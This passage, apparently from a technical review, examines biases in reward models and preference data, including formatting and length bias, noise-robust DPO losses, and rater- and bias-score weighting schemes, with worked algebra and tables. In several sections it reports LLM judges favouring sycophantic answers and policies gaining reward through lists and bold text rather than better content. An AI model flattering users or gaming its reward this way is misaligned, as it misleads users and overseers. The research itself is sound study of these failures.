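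A small number of consistent labels can create a formatting bias. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) removed every pair containing the format under study from a dataset, then added pairs that differed only in that format, with the formatted answer always chosen. When the added pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%, and for bold text from 57.5% to 88%. The remaining data contained no examples of the format, so nothing contradicted the new labels. A real dataset, where the formatted answer is chosen in some pairs and rejected in others, would probably be harder to bias.

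Zhang and colleagues then used these reward models to train policies. In one method, direct preference optimization (DPO), the policy trained on pairs of answers ranked by the reward model, without a separate reward-maximizing stage. After training, the policies used more lists and bold text. The increase was larger when the policy repeatedly generated new answers for the reward model to score, as it does in PPO and online versions of DPO. Adding a list is easier for a policy than improving the content, and each new round of scoring rewards the change again.

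### Flattery, fluff and fog

Natural answers differ in many ways at once, so a correlation with length may reflect something else. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues isolated five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They used 100 questions for each feature. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites avoids mistaking the effects of rewriting for effects of the feature.

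Three people judged each pair, and their majority vote counted as the human preference. The researchers themselves judged the pairs for vagueness because the questions required technical knowledge. Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters scored the same pairs. All four were trained on the Skywork collection of preference data.

Averaged over the five features, the reward models favored the altered answer in more than 60% of pairs and disagreed with the human majority in 39.4%. They chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9%. Disagreement was lowest for structure, because the models chose the structured answer 89.5% of the time and people chose it about as often. The models and people chose the sycophantic answer at similar overall rates but in different cases, so they still disagreed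 on about 41% of those pairs. Some disagreement is unavoidable, since the three human judges often disagreed among themselves.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. The models chose the sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. Replacing human raters with a language model could therefore make this bias worse.

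Across the rewritten pairs, the average correlation between a feature and the choice was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences than of people's. The change of sign matters more than the ratio because it shows that, on average, the model favored responses with these features while people slightly disfavored them.

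To find the cause, the researchers examined 2,500 pairs from the training data. When only one answer had a list structure, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Training on these labels could have taught the reward models to favor both features, but the results do not show that training always enlarged the preference. The models chose jargon 47.5% of the time, less often than the original raters did. Much of the disagreement over jargon may arise because the people who judged the rewritten pairs liked it less than the original raters did.

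Structure is a better example of amplification, since a 65.5% preference for it in the labels became an 89.5% preference in the models. Even this increase doesn't require an error in learning. If raters choose the structured version of an otherwise identical answer 65.5% of the time, a perfectly fitted reward model scores that version about 0.64 higher. A fixed reward model gives it the higher score every time, even though raters choose the other version about a third of the time.

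### Adding counterexamples

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to repair the reward models by adding pairs in which the biased answer loses. They selected training pairs where neither answer had a given feature and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They created 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature and trained the models further on them, adding 250 ordinary examples for structure and for jargon.

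This method adds evidence against the feature, so it can reverse a majority in the data. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often models and people chose the altered answer fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The table shows the changes for each feature in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in how often models choose it | Change in disagreement with people | 95% confidence interval for the change in disagreement |
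|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The improvement is clear only for vagueness and jargon. For structure and sycophancy, the models already chose the feature no more often than people did, so pushing them away from it could easily make them worse. The counterexamples make this more likely, because an answer with the added feature always loses, even if a list would have suited the question. Training on length, jargon and vagueness together also moved the models closer to people's choices and lowered accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by only about 0.9%.

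Overcorrection also appears in newer reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on short and long versions of correct answers to math problems. An older model scored the long versions higher. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected data to remove that bias, scored the long versions lower and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. All five also scored wrong answers higher when they were stated with confidence than when they were stated with doubt.

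Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a policy with their repaired reward models, so the effect on behavior is unknown. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested a different remedy by training a small language model with GRPO and subtracting a penalty for long answers from the reward. The answers became shorter, but they also expressed more confidence, and the model got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. Tests that score only a fixed set of answers can miss this kind of side effect, because it appears in the new answers that the policy learns to write.

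## One fixed weight for every comparison: the case for it and why it fails

Developers can allow for unreliable labels by choosing one number, such as an error rate or a value of β, and applying it to the whole dataset so that every label counts a little less. This is a sound approach to random mistakes, and its only drawback is that it requires more data. It fails when a bias leads most labelers to choose the wrong answer, because the same constant applies to both the right and wrong labels.

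### The case for a constant error rate

Suppose raters would choose the better of two answers with probability q, but an unrelated slip then reverses each label with probability ε. The better answer's share of the recorded labels is

(1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q).

If q is 73%, the share of labels favoring the better answer falls to 64% at ε = 0.2 and to 55% at ε = 0.4. It stays above one half for every ε below one half, so we can still identify the better answer with enough labels. A constant β is justified for the same reason. We need more labels when β is low, but the majority still favors the better answer.

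The idea is almost as old as the training of neural reward models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked contractors to compare clips of simulated robots and Atari games. The clips lasted one or two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds to respond. The researchers assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which turns the Bradley–Terry formula into

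P(a chosen over b) = 0.9 · σ(r(a) − r(b)) + 0.05.

They made this change because people sometimes make mistakes even on easy comparisons, and the ordinary formula assigns such mistakes almost no probability. If the rejected clip's reward is 10 higher than the chosen clip's, one wrong label has a loss of about 10 under the ordinary formula, and training may distort the rewards to reduce it. The modified formula caps the loss at about 3.

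Later researchers designed losses for any known error rate, mostly for DPO. DPO treats the change in an answer's log-probability during training as its reward, so the algebra is the same as for a reward model. Let L be the ordinary loss for a label as recorded, and L′ the loss for the same pair with the label reversed. Two common corrections are

conservative loss = (1 − ε)L + εL′

robust loss = [(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε).

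Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) proposed the robust loss in *Provably Robust DPO* and credited the conservative one to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell. The conservative loss stops the model from becoming too confident in any label. The robust loss equals, on average, the loss clean labels would produce. With ε = 0.2, a correct label contributes (0.8L − 0.2L′)/0.6, and a reversed one contributes (0.8L′ − 0.2L)/0.6. Since 80% of labels are correct and 20% are reversed, the L′ terms cancel and the average is exactly L, the clean-label loss.

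Chowdhury and colleagues derive an error bound which implies that the robust loss needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as training on clean data would. The factor is 1.6 at an error rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20% and 25 at 40%.

The correction also helped when applied to reward models. The task was to complete film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. With 40% of the labels reversed at random, a language model trained with an ordinary reward model earned an average reward of 0.78, compared with 0.99 when the labels were clean. The conservative loss raised the noisy-label average to 0.87, and the robust loss raised it to 0.94.

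The researchers knew the error rate because they had added the errors themselves. For real data, they suggest cross-validation, which means choosing the rate that works best on labels held back from training. But if most of the raters share a mistake, their held-back labels will contain it too, so cross-validation cannot detect it.

The robust loss has since become textbook material. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), error rates of 5% to 20% cover most real annotation noise, and at 50% nothing can be learned. But a dataset with a modest overall error rate can still contain questions on which most labels are wrong.

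### Random errors and errors that depend on content

Constant corrections have had mixed results even against random errors. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) tested two such corrections, giving both the true error rate. They trained a small language model on 19,852 comparisons after reversing some of the labels at random. A separate reward model then judged how often the trained model's answers beat those of a model trained with ordinary DPO on the original labels. A score of 50% means equal quality.

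| Loss | 10% of labels reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Robust | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| Conservative | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |

The robust loss repaired part of the damage, while the conservative loss did worse than no correction. When Cho, Ahn and Yun trained three models on a standard dataset without added errors (*PLC-DPO*, 2026), the conservative loss beat ordinary DPO in only 3 of 21 comparisons.

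Errors that depend on the content are harder to correct. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) simulated them in *When Human Preferences Flip* by scoring each pair on features such as answer length and reversing the label whenever the score passed a threshold. Pairs of a certain kind were therefore always mislabeled, though most labels in the dataset were still right. The table shows how often the trained models ranked clean test pairs correctly.

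| Method | No labels reversed | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
| Conservative loss | 67.2% | 59.0% | 53.9% |
| Robust loss | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% |
| Separate error rate for each pair | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% |

With 40% of the labels reversed, the robust loss did worse than guessing. Xu and colleagues' method, which estimates an error rate for each pair, stayed near 70%. It had an advantage because it estimated the rates from answer length, one of the features the researchers used to create the errors, and real errors may be harder to predict.

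The models' written answers did not always degrade as much as their rankings. On this dataset, the policy trained with the conservative loss beat its starting model about 67% of the time, both with the original labels and with 40% of them reversed. On another dataset, its win rate fell from 88% to 49%.

The theory behind noise-robust losses usually assumes that the majority is right. The guarantee in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) assumes that people choose an answer more than half of the time exactly when its true reward is higher. Chowdhury and colleagues also require that the share of reversed labels, ε, is below half. They show that the robust loss adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to how strongly each label pushes the rewards apart. At ε = 0.4 this adds 2 to an ordinary push that is never more than 1. Wrong labels therefore also push harder in the wrong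 direction, and the method works only because correct labels outnumber them.

### What a constant β does to a biased majority

Horter and colleagues tested constant values of β by experiment. They did not derive the outcome, but a few lines of algebra predict it.

Consider one question with a ground-truth answer and a biased answer. Let p be the share of labels that choose the ground-truth answer, and let d be its lead, meaning its reward minus the reward of the biased answer. The average loss is

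−p · log σ(βd) − (1 − p) · log σ(−βd).

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when σ(βd) = p. Solving for d gives

d = ln(p / (1 − p)) / β.

The reward model thus reproduces the observed shares, whatever caused them. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove the general case in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* They also show that when no set of rewards can match all the shares, training finds the closest fit, giving more weight to pairs that raters compared more often.

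For the three-to-one labels that Horter and colleagues simulated, p is 1/4.

| Constant β | Best-fitting lead of the ground-truth answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | −1.10 |
| 0.9 | −1.22 |
| 0.5 | −2.20 |
| 0.1 | −10.99 |

The lead is negative for every positive constant, and a lower constant widens the wrong gap. If raters barely respond to differences in reward but still choose one answer three times out of four, the formula implies that that answer's reward is far higher than the other's.

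Stopping training early does not help. A briefly trained model may have a smaller gap than the table shows, especially with a low β, but training moves the gap toward the biased answer from the first steps.

A constant β also cannot help when a reward model learns from many questions at once. Changing β only rescales the rewards, as long as the model can scale its outputs, which its final layer allows. The ranking of the answers to each question stays the same.

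Even the smallest gap in the table is enough to make a policy favor biased answers. Horter and colleagues trained their policies at k = 25, the same optimization strength that Singhal and colleagues used. At that strength, a gap of 1.10 multiplies the odds of the biased answer by 3²⁵, or more than 800 billion, in the optimal policy. Real training stops well short of this limit, but the calculation fits Horter and colleagues' finding that policies trained with any of the four constants almost always gave biased answers.

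Developers can also leave β at 1 and multiply the whole loss by a constant. This changes the size of every training step, as a different learning rate would, but not the point where the slope is zero, so the best-fitting lead remains −1.10. Horter and colleagues trained with AdamW, an optimizer that adjusts its steps to the usual size of the slopes and would cancel most of the change in step size.

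### What a constant error rate does to a biased majority

The losses with a known error rate lead to the same ranking. If developers assume a rate ε below one half, the conservative loss gives

d = ln[(p(1 − 2ε) + ε) / (1 − ε − p(1 − 2ε))],

and the robust loss gives

d = ln[(p − ε) / (1 − p − ε)].

The table applies these formulas to three biased labels for each truthful one.

| Assumed error rate | Lead with the conservative loss | Lead with the robust loss |
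|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.10 | −1.10 |
| 5% | −0.97 | −1.25 |
| 10% | −0.85 | −1.47 |
| 20% | −0.62 | −2.40 |
| 40% | −0.20 | no lower limit |

The conservative loss narrows the biased answer's lead but never closes it. The robust loss widens the lead because it treats errors as equally likely in both directions. Suppose that 25 of 100 labels are for the ground-truth answer, 75 are for the biased one, and developers assume an error rate of 20%. The robust loss in effect removes 20 labels from each side as presumed mistakes, leaving 5 against 55, so the biased answer leads by eleven to one instead of three to one. At an assumed rate of 25% or more, no labels for the ground-truth answer remain, and the lead grows for as long as training continues.

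The formula that Christiano and colleagues used has the same effect. It assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time, which amounts to an error rate of 5%, so the best-fitting lead is again −1.25.

### Random weights

A random weight also fails if every label on a question shares it. Horter and colleagues included such a weight as a control, to check whether the benefit of their method came merely from varying β. They drew one random β for each question, so the formula for a constant β applies within each question. The wrong gap varies in size from question to question but keeps the same sign.

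Drawing a new weight for each label does not change the sign of the lead either, provided there are many labels and the draw does not depend on which answer the rater chose. Suppose β is 0.1 for half of the biased labels and half of the truthful ones, and 1 for the rest. With three biased labels for each truthful one, the best-fitting lead is −1.22.

When a question has only a few labels, random weights can overturn a biased majority by chance. If one label is truthful and three are biased, and each gets a random weight between 0 and 1, the truthful label outweighs the other three combined with probability 1/24, or about 4%. Random weights would overturn a correct three-to-one majority just as often.

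### The break-even condition

These cases follow from a single condition. When two answers have equal rewards, each label pushes them apart in proportion to its weight, whether the weight multiplies the loss or serves as β inside the formula. With weights of zero or more, the loss has no false minima, so the initial direction of the combined push determines which answer ends up ahead. The ground-truth answer gets the higher reward exactly when

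p × (mean weight on its labels) > (1 − p) × (mean weight on labels for the biased answer).

Dividing both sides of the inequality shows that the mean weight on truthful labels must be more than (1 − p)/p times the mean weight on biased ones. That factor is 3 when there are three biased labels for each truthful one, and 5 when there are five. On the Linda problem, 85% of Tversky and Kahneman's students chose the wrong statement, which gives a factor of 5.7. In the study by Charness and colleagues, 58% of participants who were offered no reward chose it, which gives only 1.4.

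A positive constant weight applied to all labels has a ratio of 1, and so does a random weight drawn independently of the chosen answer. Such weights cannot overturn a wrong majority, though they can preserve a correct one. The same holds for a constant error rate below one half. The algebra does not rule out a constant that applies to only some of the pairs, or one that reverses labels.

### A constant weight on flagged pairs

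If a detector flags labels that look biased, developers can give every flagged label the same weight w and every other label a weight of 1. This can work even though w is constant, because whether a label is flagged depends on which answer the rater chose.

Assume that the detector flags 80% of the biased labels and wrongly flags 20% of the truthful ones. With three biased labels for each truthful one, the total weight on each side, as a fraction of all labels, is

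truthful: 0.25 × (0.8 + 0.2w)

biased: 0.75 × (0.2 + 0.8w).

| Weight on flagged labels (w) | Truthful vs. biased weight at 3:1 | Truthful vs. biased weight at 5:1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 vs. 0.150 | 0.133 vs. 0.167 |
| 0.05 | 0.203 vs. 0.180 | 0.135 vs. 0.200 |
| 0.1 | 0.205 vs. 0.210 | 0.137 vs. 0.233 |
| 0.5 | 0.225 vs. 0.450 | 0.150 vs. 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.250 vs. 0.750 | 0.167 vs. 0.833 |

At three to one, the scheme works if developers discard the flagged labels, but it narrowly fails if they keep those labels at a tenth of their weight. The break-even point is w = 0.091. It is this low because 60% of all labels are both biased and flagged.

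Discarding the flagged labels removes 65% of the data. The remaining labels favor the ground-truth answer by only four to three, which gives it a reward lead of 0.29. In a small dataset, chance could easily reverse that margin.

When biased labels outnumber truthful ones five to one, discarding the flagged labels still leaves more biased labels than truthful ones. The detector keeps 80% of the truthful labels and 20% of the biased ones, a ratio of 4, but the condition requires a ratio above 5. Eliminating false alarms would only produce a tie if the detector still missed 20% of the biased labels. Catching 85% of the biased labels would be enough, even with the same rate of false alarms.

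### Reversing labels

Developers could also reverse suspect labels instead of down-weighting them. With the same detector, reversing every flagged label leaves 80% of the labels matching the ground-truth answer, whether the raters' original ratio was three to one or five to one. The raters' choices no longer affect the result, because the detector alone determines the final labels.

Reversing labels can work even with a single constant. The robust loss is still correct on average when the error rate is above one half, and it then favors the answer that most raters rejected. In the simulated data of Horter and colleagues, the biased answer won on every question, so anyone who knew this could have recovered the right rankings by reversing every label. Real datasets mix questions that raters mostly get right with questions they mostly get wrong, and a constant reversal would correct the rankings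 on the second group but ruin them on the first.

The labels alone do not show which questions need their labels reversed. Luo and colleagues give each label a reliability r between 0 and 1, where 1 means the label is right, 0 means it is reversed, and one half means it carries no information. They prove that if one set of rewards and reliabilities explains the data, the opposite rewards, with each r replaced by 1 − r, explain it equally well. A vote of three to one for an answer could mean that the answer is better or that most raters made the same mistake.

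Some recent methods estimate a separate reliability for each pair by comparing its label with the model's current ranking. RW-DPO, by Luo and colleagues, starts with an ordinary DPO fit, then lowers the weight of labels that strongly conflict with the model's ranking, and can reverse those labels completely. A penalty on each reduction pushes the method toward treating most labels as correct. PLC-DPO, by Cho and colleagues, uses the same kind of evidence to treat each label as a mixture of correct, reversed and tied cases.

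Both methods do well against random errors. When Luo and colleagues reversed 10% to 30% of the labels, each method won about 54% of comparisons against the model trained on the original labels. But the improvement may not come mainly from correcting labels. PLC-DPO spread its corrections evenly over right and wrong labels, and both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no labels were reversed.

A biased majority of labels would probably mislead both methods. The initial fit would rank the biased answer higher, so the truthful labels would contradict the model and lose weight. Luo and colleagues describe a similar failure even when the wrong labels are a minority overall. If the errors follow a consistent pattern, the ordinary fit moves toward that pattern, and RW-DPO stays close to its starting point.

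Their simulations tied the errors to a feature of the answers unrelated to the true preference, and measured how far the learned preferences pointed away from the true ones, where 0 is perfect. Averaged over error rates from 10% to 40%, the deviation was 0.59 for both ordinary DPO and the robust loss, and 0.57 for RW-DPO. With correct labels, it was 0.15.

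## Weights set by the rater or by the question

Developers often know who gave a label and what the task was, even when they can't tell whether the label is right. Because some people judge more carefully than others and some tasks are easier, several methods estimate reliability for each person or kind of task and use the estimate to weight all the labels from that source. To overturn a biased majority, these weights must still meet the break-even condition, which requires truthful labels to have more total weight than biased ones.

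### One β for each kind of feedback

Besides comparing options, people can teach a reward by demonstrating a task or by stopping a robot when it goes wrong. Ghosal and colleagues gave each kind of feedback its own β, since a person who compares two routes well may steer a robot badly. In simulations of a robot crossing a grid of colored squares, they estimated β from 20 responses to known rewards and then inferred an unknown reward from five more responses.

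When the simulated people erred at random, the fitted β worked almost as well as the true one. Setting β too high did more damage than setting it too low, because with a high β each mistake counts as strong evidence against the true reward. The choice of β mattered here because the researchers considered a fixed set of 1,000 candidate rewards. A reward model that can scale its outputs freely would compensate for a wrong constant β by rescaling them.

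Ghosal and colleagues also simulated systematic errors in demonstrations. Fitting β helped when people ignored the distant future or noticed only the most intense moments. It did not help when they overestimated the chance of good outcomes, and under some strong versions of this bias, no combination of reward and β reproduced their behavior well. In a study with seven real users, fitting β improved learning from demonstrations, which users gave through a difficult interface. It made little difference for comparisons, which they answered almost perfectly.

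If a dataset contains only comparisons, using one β for each kind of feedback means using one β for the whole dataset, which cannot overturn a biased majority.

### One β for each rater

In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) gave each rater a separate β and assumed that developers know it in advance. For each new comparison, their algorithm calculates which rater's judgment should improve the reward estimate most, then asks that rater, who is often not the most rational one. If answer A is slightly better than B, a perfectly rational rater always picks A, which reveals nothing about the size of the gap. A less rational rater sometimes picks B, which shows that the gap is small.

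Barnett and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true reward if every β is positive and finite. The proof therefore does not cover a bias that makes raters pick the worse answer most of the time.

Developers rarely know a rater's β. *Relatively Rational* (Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues, 2024) estimates it together with the rewards, assuming that raters share values and differ only in rationality. The comparisons determine only the ratios between the raters' βs, because doubling every β and halving every reward leaves the predictions unchanged.

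*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) traces the idea of grading workers by their own labels to a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene for items that several people have labeled. The method estimates the correct labels, usually by majority vote at first, and measures how well each worker agrees with the estimate. It then re-estimates the labels with more weight on the workers who agreed, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

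Recent methods apply similar procedures to language models. *RE-PO* (2025) estimated the reliability of 227 raters in the MultiPref dataset, found that most were reliable, and down-weighted the labels of a smaller group. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each rater was to give each label for each possible true preference, so its model can represent a rater who errs mostly in one direction.

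Both methods measure raters against a consensus that comes largely from the same labels. *RE-PO* lowers the weight of people whose labels conflict with the model's current preferences, which will include raters who resist a common bias.

### When some raters resist the bias

Suppose that rater *i* chooses the ground-truth answer to a question with probability pᵢ and has weight wᵢ. If everyone gives the same number of labels, the break-even condition becomes

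Σ wᵢpᵢ / Σ wᵢ > 1/2.

The left side is a weighted average of the raters' accuracies. With non-negative weights it can exceed one half only if at least one rater is right more than half the time.

When Tversky and Kahneman tested the Linda problem with a rating scale, 82% of untrained people and 36% of graduate students with statistical training gave the wrong answer. For example, a panel might have 80 untrained and 20 trained raters who err at these rates, with each trained rater given a weight of 1.

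| Weight on untrained raters | Total weight for the right answer | Total weight for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.2 | 72.8 |
| 0.2 | 15.7 | 20.3 |
| 0.1 | 14.2 | 13.8 |
| 0 | 12.8 | 7.2 |

The right answer wins only if untrained raters get a weight below about 0.11, so that a trained rater counts for about nine times as much. A β based on general performance is unlikely to differ that much between the two groups. If untrained raters choose the better answer to ordinary questions 75% of the time, trained raters with a β nine times as high would choose the worse one only about once in 20,000 questions. To set a weight that low, developers would have to know which raters have studied statistics, or measure reliability on probability questions separately.

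The internists who ranked a patient's likely symptoms had an error rate of 91%. If every member of a panel errs at that rate, the panel's weighted average accuracy is 9% for any non-negative weights.

### Reading a rater's labels in reverse

A negative weight could still recover the right answer from raters who are usually wrong. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) learn a trust value for each rater along with the rewards. This value replaces β and can be positive, near zero or negative. It rises when a rater's choices agree with the current rewards. If a rater consistently contradicts them, the value becomes negative and the method reverses that rater's labels.

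Two opposite explanations fit the Linda panel's data equally well, as with the reliabilities that Luo and colleagues gave to single labels. A model can rank the wrong answer higher and give the trained raters negative trust (β), or rank the right answer higher and give the untrained raters negative trust. Ruling out negative values does not solve the problem, because the best fit then ranks the wrong answer higher and gives the trained raters a β of zero.

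Hosseini and colleagues break the tie by starting with all rewards at zero and equal trust in every rater. The first training step is then close to an ordinary vote, and later steps reinforce its result. They tested this with four simulated raters, each labeling a separate set of pairs, and counted how many of 200 runs produced rewards pointing in the right direction.

| Raters | Correct direction with rewards starting at zero | Correct direction with large random starting rewards |
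|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

They then tried all 66 mixtures of reliable, random and reversed raters in a group of ten. Starting from zero, the method found the right direction about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered reversed ones. It did little better than chance when the numbers were equal, and it learned the opposite reward when reversed raters were in the majority. The method also trained better policies than equal weighting in four simulated robot tasks, but reliable raters were the majority in all of them.

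A cognitive bias usually affects only some of a person's choices. In another simulation, one of four raters gave reversed answers 25% or 50% of the time and reliable answers otherwise. That rater's trust value ended up near zero or slightly positive, so the method gave all of the rater's labels less weight and reversed none. One trust value per person can't separate good judgment on most questions from a consistent error on a few.

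### Reliability as a function of the rater's background

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, predict reliability from information about the rater, such as age, education and experience with language models. If x stands for this information, the model is

P(a chosen over b) = σ(β(x) · (r(a) − r(b))), with β(x) = ψ₀(x) + γ·ψ(x).

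Here ψ₀ and ψ are fixed functions that turn the rater's background into numbers, and γ are coefficients learned in training. The model can estimate β even for a rater who has given few labels, because it also uses labels from raters with similar backgrounds.

The value of β(x) can be zero or negative. If it is −1.1 and the better answer's reward is higher by 1, the model predicts that the rater will choose the better answer only 25% of the time. The model can therefore fit labels that favor the biased answer three to one while still giving the better answer the higher reward, which no constant positive β can do.

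Training alternates between adjusting the rewards with γ fixed and adjusting γ with the new rewards fixed. The joint problem can have false minima even though neither step has them on its own, so the result may depend on the starting point.

Liu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the total squared error in the reward and reliability parameters after T rounds on n comparisons is at most

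ρᵀb² + C/n.

The constant ρ lies between 0 and 1, b limits how far the starting values may be from the true values, and C depends on the problem and the required confidence. The first term shrinks as training continues, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows.

This guarantee requires that both the reward and β(x) are linear functions of known, bounded features. Raters' backgrounds and the pairs of answers must vary enough to identify the coefficients, and errors in one set of coefficients must have only a weak effect on the other. Training must also start close to the true values. This last condition matters most when the majority of raters are biased, because the theorem does not cover training that starts near the opposite of the true rewards.

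The term ψ₀(x), whose coefficient is fixed at 1, determines which raters' preferences the model inverts. Without this term, a reward function and its negative would again fit the data equally well. Including it amounts in effect to assuming that one known feature raises reliability. If that feature actually lowers reliability, the best fit reverses the sign of every reward.

When Liu and colleagues apply their method to language models, they also treat the rater's background as independent of the prompt and answers. Each person then has the same β for a greeting, a poem and the Linda problem. If a person judges greetings well but falls for the conjunction fallacy, the model can fit both sets of choices only by giving the wrong answer about Linda a higher reward than the right one.

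They fitted the model to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, which has 1,500 raters, and turned differences in the raters' scores into choices. The rewards used features from a small pre-trained language model. Each coefficient is the difference in β between a group and its reference group.

| Rater characteristic | Difference in β | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 55–64 | 0.283 | 0.277 to 0.289 |
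| Somewhat familiar with language models | 0.203 | 0.196 to 0.210 |
| Male | 0.053 | 0.050 to 0.057 |
| Fluent in English | 0.009 | 0.004 to 0.014 |
| Unsure whether they have used a language model directly | −0.079 | −0.087 to −0.070 |

Liu and colleagues interpret higher β values as greater rationality, but PRISM has no correct answers, so a high β means only that a group's choices fit the shared reward function well. Older raters may judge more carefully, or their tastes may be closer to those of the whole sample. The narrow intervals also depend on treating all comparisons as independent, although each rater supplied about 28 on average. The effect of fluency is statistically significant but tiny, changing the chance of choosing the better answer by at most about 0.2 percentage points at a reward gap of 1.

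The model also estimates how uncertain each reward is. Liu and colleagues used these estimates in best-of-N selection, choosing the answer with the highest lower confidence bound instead of the highest estimated reward. A separate reward model scored the answers chosen this way higher in 17 of 20 comparisons, although most gains were small. Both selection methods used the same learned rewards, so the result does not show whether weighting raters by background improved those rewards or removed a bias.

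### Weights for whole questions

Reliability can also depend on how hard a question is to judge. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan, 2024) adjusts the Bradley–Terry model according to how closely a rater's feedback is likely to match their true preferences. According to Horter and colleagues, the method estimates this from signals such as clicks and time spent, or from a model's prediction of the question's difficulty. The resulting reward models gave more weight to factual accuracy than standard ones did. Hosseini and colleagues report that RAPL, a 2025 method, also weights reward-model training by the estimated reliability of each judgment.

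A weight that depends only on the question scales that question's truthful and biased labels equally, so a three-to-one majority for the biased answer stays three to one. Such a weight can help only indirectly, by letting the model learn more from other questions.

Suppose a reward model learns a single number, the extra reward for answers that obey the conjunction rule. Half of its labels come from personality sketches like Linda's, where raters choose the correct answer 25% of the time. The other half come from questions about dice, where they choose it 65% of the time. With equal weights, the correct answer gets 45% of the labels, and its reward is 0.20 lower than the incorrect answer's. If developers multiply the loss on the sketches by 0.1, the correct answer's weighted share rises to 61%, and its reward is 0.46 higher. Any weight on the sketches below 0.6 gives the correct answer the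 higher reward.

A more flexible reward model can learn separate scores for the sketches and the dice questions. The best fit for the sketches is then still a deficit of 1.10 at any weight above zero. At zero weight, the model's scores for the sketches depend entirely on how well it generalizes from the dice questions. Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan's reward models may have learned to reward accuracy in a similar way, from questions on which raters could recognize it.

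Horter and colleagues object that down-weighting a whole question also reduces the influence of raters who avoided the bias. In their data, where the biased answer won on every question, weights based on the question alone did no better than a constant β.

Making β depend on both the rater and the question would address part of this objection. Hosseini and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Czempin and colleagues that learns such values but does not allow them to be negative. On the Linda panel, it could in principle set β to zero for untrained raters on probability questions and keep it positive elsewhere. But the labels on those questions would push it toward the untrained majority. Czempin and colleagues also use a trusted subset of the data to choose which version of the trained model to keep.

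## Weights set by how biased the chosen answer looks

A weight that depends only on the rater or the question cannot separate the right labels on a question from the wrong ones that come from the same source. Horter and colleagues instead base the weight on the answer the rater chose. A language-model judge estimates how likely the choice is to reflect a cognitive bias, and the label's β falls as this estimate rises. If the judge is right often enough, truthful labels get more weight than biased labels on the same question, as the break-even condition requires.

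### From a bias score to a weight

The judge's estimate is the bias score, D_f, a number between 0 and 1. Horter and colleagues turn it into a weight with the formula

β = σ(k(θ − D_f)).

The threshold θ is the score at which β equals one half. Labels with lower scores get a β closer to 1, and those with higher scores get one closer to 0. The constant k sets how abruptly the weight changes around the threshold. It is unrelated to the k that denotes optimization strength in policy training.

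On CogBias, the larger of the two datasets in the study, k was 30 and θ was 0.40. A label with a score of 0.30 gets a weight of σ(3) = 0.953, and a label with a score of 0.50 gets σ(−3) = 0.047. The first weight is 20 times the second, far more than the factor of 3 needed for truthful labels to outweigh biased ones that outnumber them three to one. Scores of 0.38 and 0.42 give weights of 0.646 and 0.354, a ratio of only 1.8, so the biased labels still outweigh the truthful ones.

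The table applies the formula to four pairs of scores. The last column gives the best-fitting lead of the ground-truth answer when biased labels outnumber truthful ones three to one.

| Score of ground-truth answer | Score of biased answer | Weights | Ratio | Lead of ground-truth answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.953 and 0.047 | 20 | 2.57 |
| 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.818 and 0.182 | 4.5 | 0.72 |
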